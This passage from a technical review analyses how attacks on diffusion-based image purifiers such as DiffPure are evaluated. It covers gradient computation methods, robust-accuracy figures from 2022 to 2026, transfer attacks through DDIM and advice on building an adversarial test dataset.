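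Lee and Kim compared two ways of computing attack gradients on a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise during denoising and takes ten steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fitted in memory. Robust accuracy was 70.5% when the attack used the adjoint method and 36.0% when it used backpropagation. The purifier, the number of steps and the type of attack were the same, so about half of the apparent robustness came from the adjoint method's poor gradients.

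Computing gradients through the full DiffPure process needed too much memory, so Lee and Kim computed them through a shortened process that removes the same total noise in 20 larger steps. They then tested the resulting images on the real 100-step purifier, where robust accuracy was 46.8%. It was 50.1% when the shortened process had ten steps and 62.9% when it had four, so shortening the process too far weakens the attack.

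Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient for a given run. The program saves the picture after each denoising step, along with the random noise used in that step, and discards the network's internal signals. It then works backwards through the steps, reloading one picture at a time, repeating the step, computing its derivative and freeing the memory. A hundred CIFAR-10 pictures at four bytes per value take only about 1.2 MB. Kang and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from this kind of recomputation, but it roughly doubled the running time for a different purifier in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

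DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, combines recomputation with an extra loss. A picture passes through each noise level twice, once as the purifier adds noise and once as it removes the noise. The attacker uses the extra loss to make the two versions differ, which provides useful gradients partway through the process. Du and colleagues compared the code and concluded that, against DiffPure, DiffAttack still relies on the adjoint method and so doesn't use the exact gradient.

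### DiffPure's robust accuracy, 2022 to 2026

All the tests below use DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a noise level of 0.1.

| Test | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, March 2023 | PGD | adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, March 2023 | AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.60% |
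| Lee and Kim, March 2023 | PGD | shortened process | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, November 2023 | DiffAttack | see above | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, May 2026, one purification | Auto-PGD | exact | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, May 2026, 50 purifications | Auto-PGD | exact | 42.75% |

The fall from 70.64% to 42.75% combines several changes. Lee and Kim's two PGD results give the clearest comparison, because only the gradient method differs between them, and robust accuracy drops by 27.5 points. The last row is for a somewhat different defence, because DiffPure normally purifies each picture once. The 45.69% figure is therefore the one to compare with the earlier results. It is only 1.2 points below Lee and Kim's, which could easily be chance, since each team used just over 500 randomly chosen pictures, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. Most of the correction to DiffPure's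 published robustness had happened by March 2023.

Du and colleagues report a larger advantage for exact gradients. With PGD and one purification, they measured robust accuracy of 43.5% for exact gradients and 50.4% for the shortened process. But clean accuracy was 88.8% in the exact-gradient test and 80.0% in the other, so the purifier was not set up the same way in both. Exact gradients took 18 minutes per image, compared with about 4 for the shortened process. The adjoint method was the weakest of the three and also the slowest, at 23 minutes.

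The DiffAttack figure may come from only 64 images. Kang and colleagues state that they used 512, but all six of their DiffAttack results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/64 (46.88% is 30/64). With a sample of 64, the margin of error would be about 12 points.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the published robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure is 40.9% with the adjoint method, 38.7% in Lee and Kim's test, 28.1% with DiffAttack, and 24% with exact gradients and one purification. The number of attack steps differs here too. Lee and Kim used 20 PGD steps, while Du and colleagues used 50 but tested only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

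### Scoring saved images again

A randomised purifier can misclassify a picture by chance. Suppose it handles an attacked picture correctly on 95% of runs. An attack program that checks the answer after each of 100 steps, and counts the first error as a success, has a 99.4% chance of recording a success even if the attack never improves.

Du and colleagues therefore separate the attack from the scoring. The attack program saves one final image per photograph. A second program purifies each saved image 50 times, averages the classifier's scores and takes the highest class as the answer. When they ran DiffAttack on their own 510 pictures and scored it this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57%, or 55.49% with a single purification, compared with the published 46.88%. Images from the adjoint attack left robust accuracy at 91.67%, so that attack had done almost nothing. (The paper gives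 the sample for the adjoint test as 100 images, but 91.67% isn't possible with 100. It fits 55 out of 60.)

Repeated scoring also makes results more stable. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 pictures in three separate trials.

| Trial | One purification | 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 58.3% |

Averaging, like the majority votes described earlier, can raise or lower the score. In the l-infinity test it lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%. Under a weaker l2 attack, which failed on most pictures, it raised robust accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7%. A tester should report both the single-run and averaged scores, since 50 runs may be impractical in a real system.

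This separation suits a stored dataset because the slow part happens only once. For a purifier that takes 1,500 small steps, Du and colleagues needed 13 minutes per image for the full evaluation and 27 seconds to score a saved image again. Anyone with the files can later repeat the scoring with one, 20 or 50 purifications. The same purifier's robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients, an even larger correction than DiffPure's.

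The maker should save the last image or the one with the highest loss, rather than the first that caused an error. In an example that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss was much lower at the first error than later in the attack, so an image saved at that point may not cause an error on the next run.

### Images made through one purifier

Attacking each purifier separately would take a lot of computation. In July 2026 Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made by attacking one purifier also work against others. They attacked DDIM, a diffusion purifier whose gradients are easy to compute because it has only three denoising steps. They ran 40 steps of PGD through DDIM and a ResNet-50 on 500 photographs at 4/255, averaging five random runs per step. Then they tested the resulting images on the same ResNet-50 with each of eight other purifiers in place of DDIM.

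| Purifier under test | Errors on unaltered images | Errors on images made against the ResNet-50 alone | Errors on images made through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
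| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of 80.4% includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier. The eight purifiers alone average 79.5%, counting their errors on unaltered images.

Results on the easier images can be misleading. SSNI makes the fewest errors on unaltered images and does about as well as DiffPure on images made against the ResNet-50 alone, but it does far worse than DiffPure on images made through DDIM. This may be because it adds too little noise to smooth perturbations, as it did in the web-agent tests.

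The attack's success depends heavily on the substitute. Images made through the averaging filter fooled the Gaussian-blur purifier every time but fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Images made through DDIM worked against both. The most useful substitute is therefore a fairly strong purifier that the attacker can still differentiate through.

A change of 4/255 is too small for visible damage to explain these results. A targeted test at 16/255 supports the same conclusion. DiffPure's output received the attacker's chosen label for 66.0% of the images made through DDIM and for none of those made against the ResNet-50 alone.

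Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ran several published attacks through the same substitute.

| Attack | What distinguishes it | Average success on the eight purifiers |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | assumes the purifier returns its input | 47.6% |
| DiffBreak | limits perceptual distance (LPIPS) instead of the largest pixel change | 59.1% |
| DiffHammer | combines five random runs differently from EOT's plain average | 64.3% |
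| DiffPGD | uses one random run per step | 65.6% |
| DiffAttack | adds a loss at intermediate noise levels | 76.2% |
| PGD with EOT | nothing beyond the ordinary loss | 79.5% |

This table compares how well the attacks transfer from DDIM, so it doesn't rank them for direct use against a purifier. DiffBreak's figure is also hard to compare with the rest because it used a different limit. Still, plain PGD did at least as well as the specialised methods once it had usable gradients and enough runs to average.

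Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that purifiers share vulnerabilities, so breaking one exposes the others. They support this with maps of how each purifier responds to small random changes, which overlap for every pair of purifiers. The maps are weaker evidence than the transfer results because their similarity score also rises when two purifiers suppress changes in the same places, and an attacker can't exploit those places.

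A more important limit is that every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50, so the attacker knew the classifier exactly and the test covers transfer between purifiers only. If the classifier changed too, the attacks would probably succeed less often, perhaps much less, since ordinary PGD images transferred poorly between classifiers in the same paper.

### Evidence that some purifiers resist

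The best results against purifier-aware attacks come from learned compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers that compress and rebuild an ImageNet picture before classification. Some are designed to stay close to the original pixels. Others are designed for realism and generate plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed it. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy under the strongest attack the team found for each purifier.

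| Compression method | 4/255, less realistic | 4/255, more realistic | 16/255, less realistic | 16/255, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.0% | – |
| Hyperprior and its realistic counterpart, HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 2.9% | 6.4% |

Realism helped in every comparison. The team argues that this is because realistic output keeps the picture within the range of images the classifier was trained on, while the invented detail obscures the perturbation. They attacked their own purifiers using real gradients, BPDA with a network trained to imitate the purifier, and attacks on the compression itself. They also argue that hidden gradients don't explain the result.

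However, their attacks used only ten PGD steps by default. Huang and colleagues showed that a network can look fairly robust after ten steps and fail on most pictures after 200, so the realistic purifiers may lose much of their advantage in a longer attack. Even in the published results, they are only partly robust at 4/255 and nearly broken at 16/255.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, try to fix a weakness of diffusion purifiers that DiffBreak exposed. Added noise hides fine detail first, so a smooth, low-frequency change across a large area can survive it. TARO denoises the picture at a low and a high noise level and moves it step by step towards

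coarse result + γ · (fine result − coarse result)

The coarse result, from the higher noise level, should contain less of the perturbation, while the fine result keeps more of the object. γ controls how much detail returns. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO with PGD, BPDA, AutoAttack and DiffBreak. They report that it resists l-infinity attacks better than earlier diffusion purifiers did, but that l2 perturbations were harder to remove. These results suggest that better purifiers may withstand some attacks that defeat DiffPure, but TARO dates from May 2026, so other teams have had little time to attack it.

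TARO also shows how easily a test can go wrong. To save computation, its purifier treats the target in the formula as fixed during each update. An attacker who does the same fails to account for how changing the input also changes the target. Wesego and Rooshenas found that attacks that don't follow gradients properly through such a loop of updates can severely inflate robust accuracy.

Researchers who improve a defence often don't test it thoroughly enough. Lee and Kim's purifier scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of six shortened attacks, nine points above DiffPure. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the kind of attack that had broken DiffPure, and didn't design a new one for it.

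In the web-agent study by Lin and colleagues, Divide-and-Conquer kept accuracy above 80% on attacked shop pages, but the attacker didn't know about the purifier. In the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, images made through DDIM caused errors 69.6% of the time after Divide-and-Conquer purified them. These results seem to point in opposite directions, but the tasks and models are very different, so neither disproves the other. The shop-page result is good evidence about attackers who don't know that a diffusion purifier is in use, but much weaker evidence about those who do.

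### Adding purifier-made images to a dataset

A dataset for testing purifiers should contain images made by attacking a purifier and classifier together, as well as images made by attacking a classifier alone. The classifier-only images serve as a control. If a purifier does well on these but badly on the others, as SSNI did, its apparent strength depended on the attacker ignoring purification.

One diffusion purifier and one simple filter would be a reasonable start, each paired with at least two classifiers. With only one classifier, a tester couldn't tell whether a new system resisted the images because of its purifier or because its classifier was unfamiliar. The label for each image should give:

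- the purifier's name, exact weights, noise level and number of denoising steps
- the classifier behind it
- how the attack computed gradients, and how many random runs it averaged

Users can then separate out images made through the purifier they are testing, or through a close relative. Attacks made through a purifier that differs only in its denoising procedure are nearly as strong as white-box attacks. Lee and Kim ran the same diffusion model with two denoising procedures, DDPM and DDIM. Attacks computed through DDIM lowered the DDIM version's robust accuracy to 37.2%, and attacks computed through DDPM lowered it to 40.5%.

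Tests on ImageNet-sized pictures should use small perturbations of 1, 2 and 4/255, because larger ones would hardly distinguish one purifier from another. In the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the attacks' average success rate, including against the unpurified ResNet-50, rose from 80.4% at 4/255 to 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255.

With 1,000 photographs, these three budgets and one pairing of purifier and classifier, the maker needs 3,000 images. Making them would take just under five days at the 2.3 minutes per image that Wang, Zheng and colleagues report for DDIM. It would take more than five weeks at the 18 minutes per image that Du and colleagues needed for exact gradients through DiffPure, and their figure is for small CIFAR-10 pictures. The practical choice is therefore to use a short substitute for most of the images, and to use exact gradients through a full-length purifier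 for perhaps 100 photographs to check how much the substitute weakens the attack.

Averaging more runs is worthwhile up to a point. Averaging five runs per step instead of one raised the attack's success rate against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6% and added only 0.1 minutes per image. Ten runs raised it to 67.4% but took 21.4 minutes per image, because the runs no longer fitted in memory together. A dataset maker with a larger GPU might not see such a large increase in time, so the time is worth measuring before choosing the number of runs.
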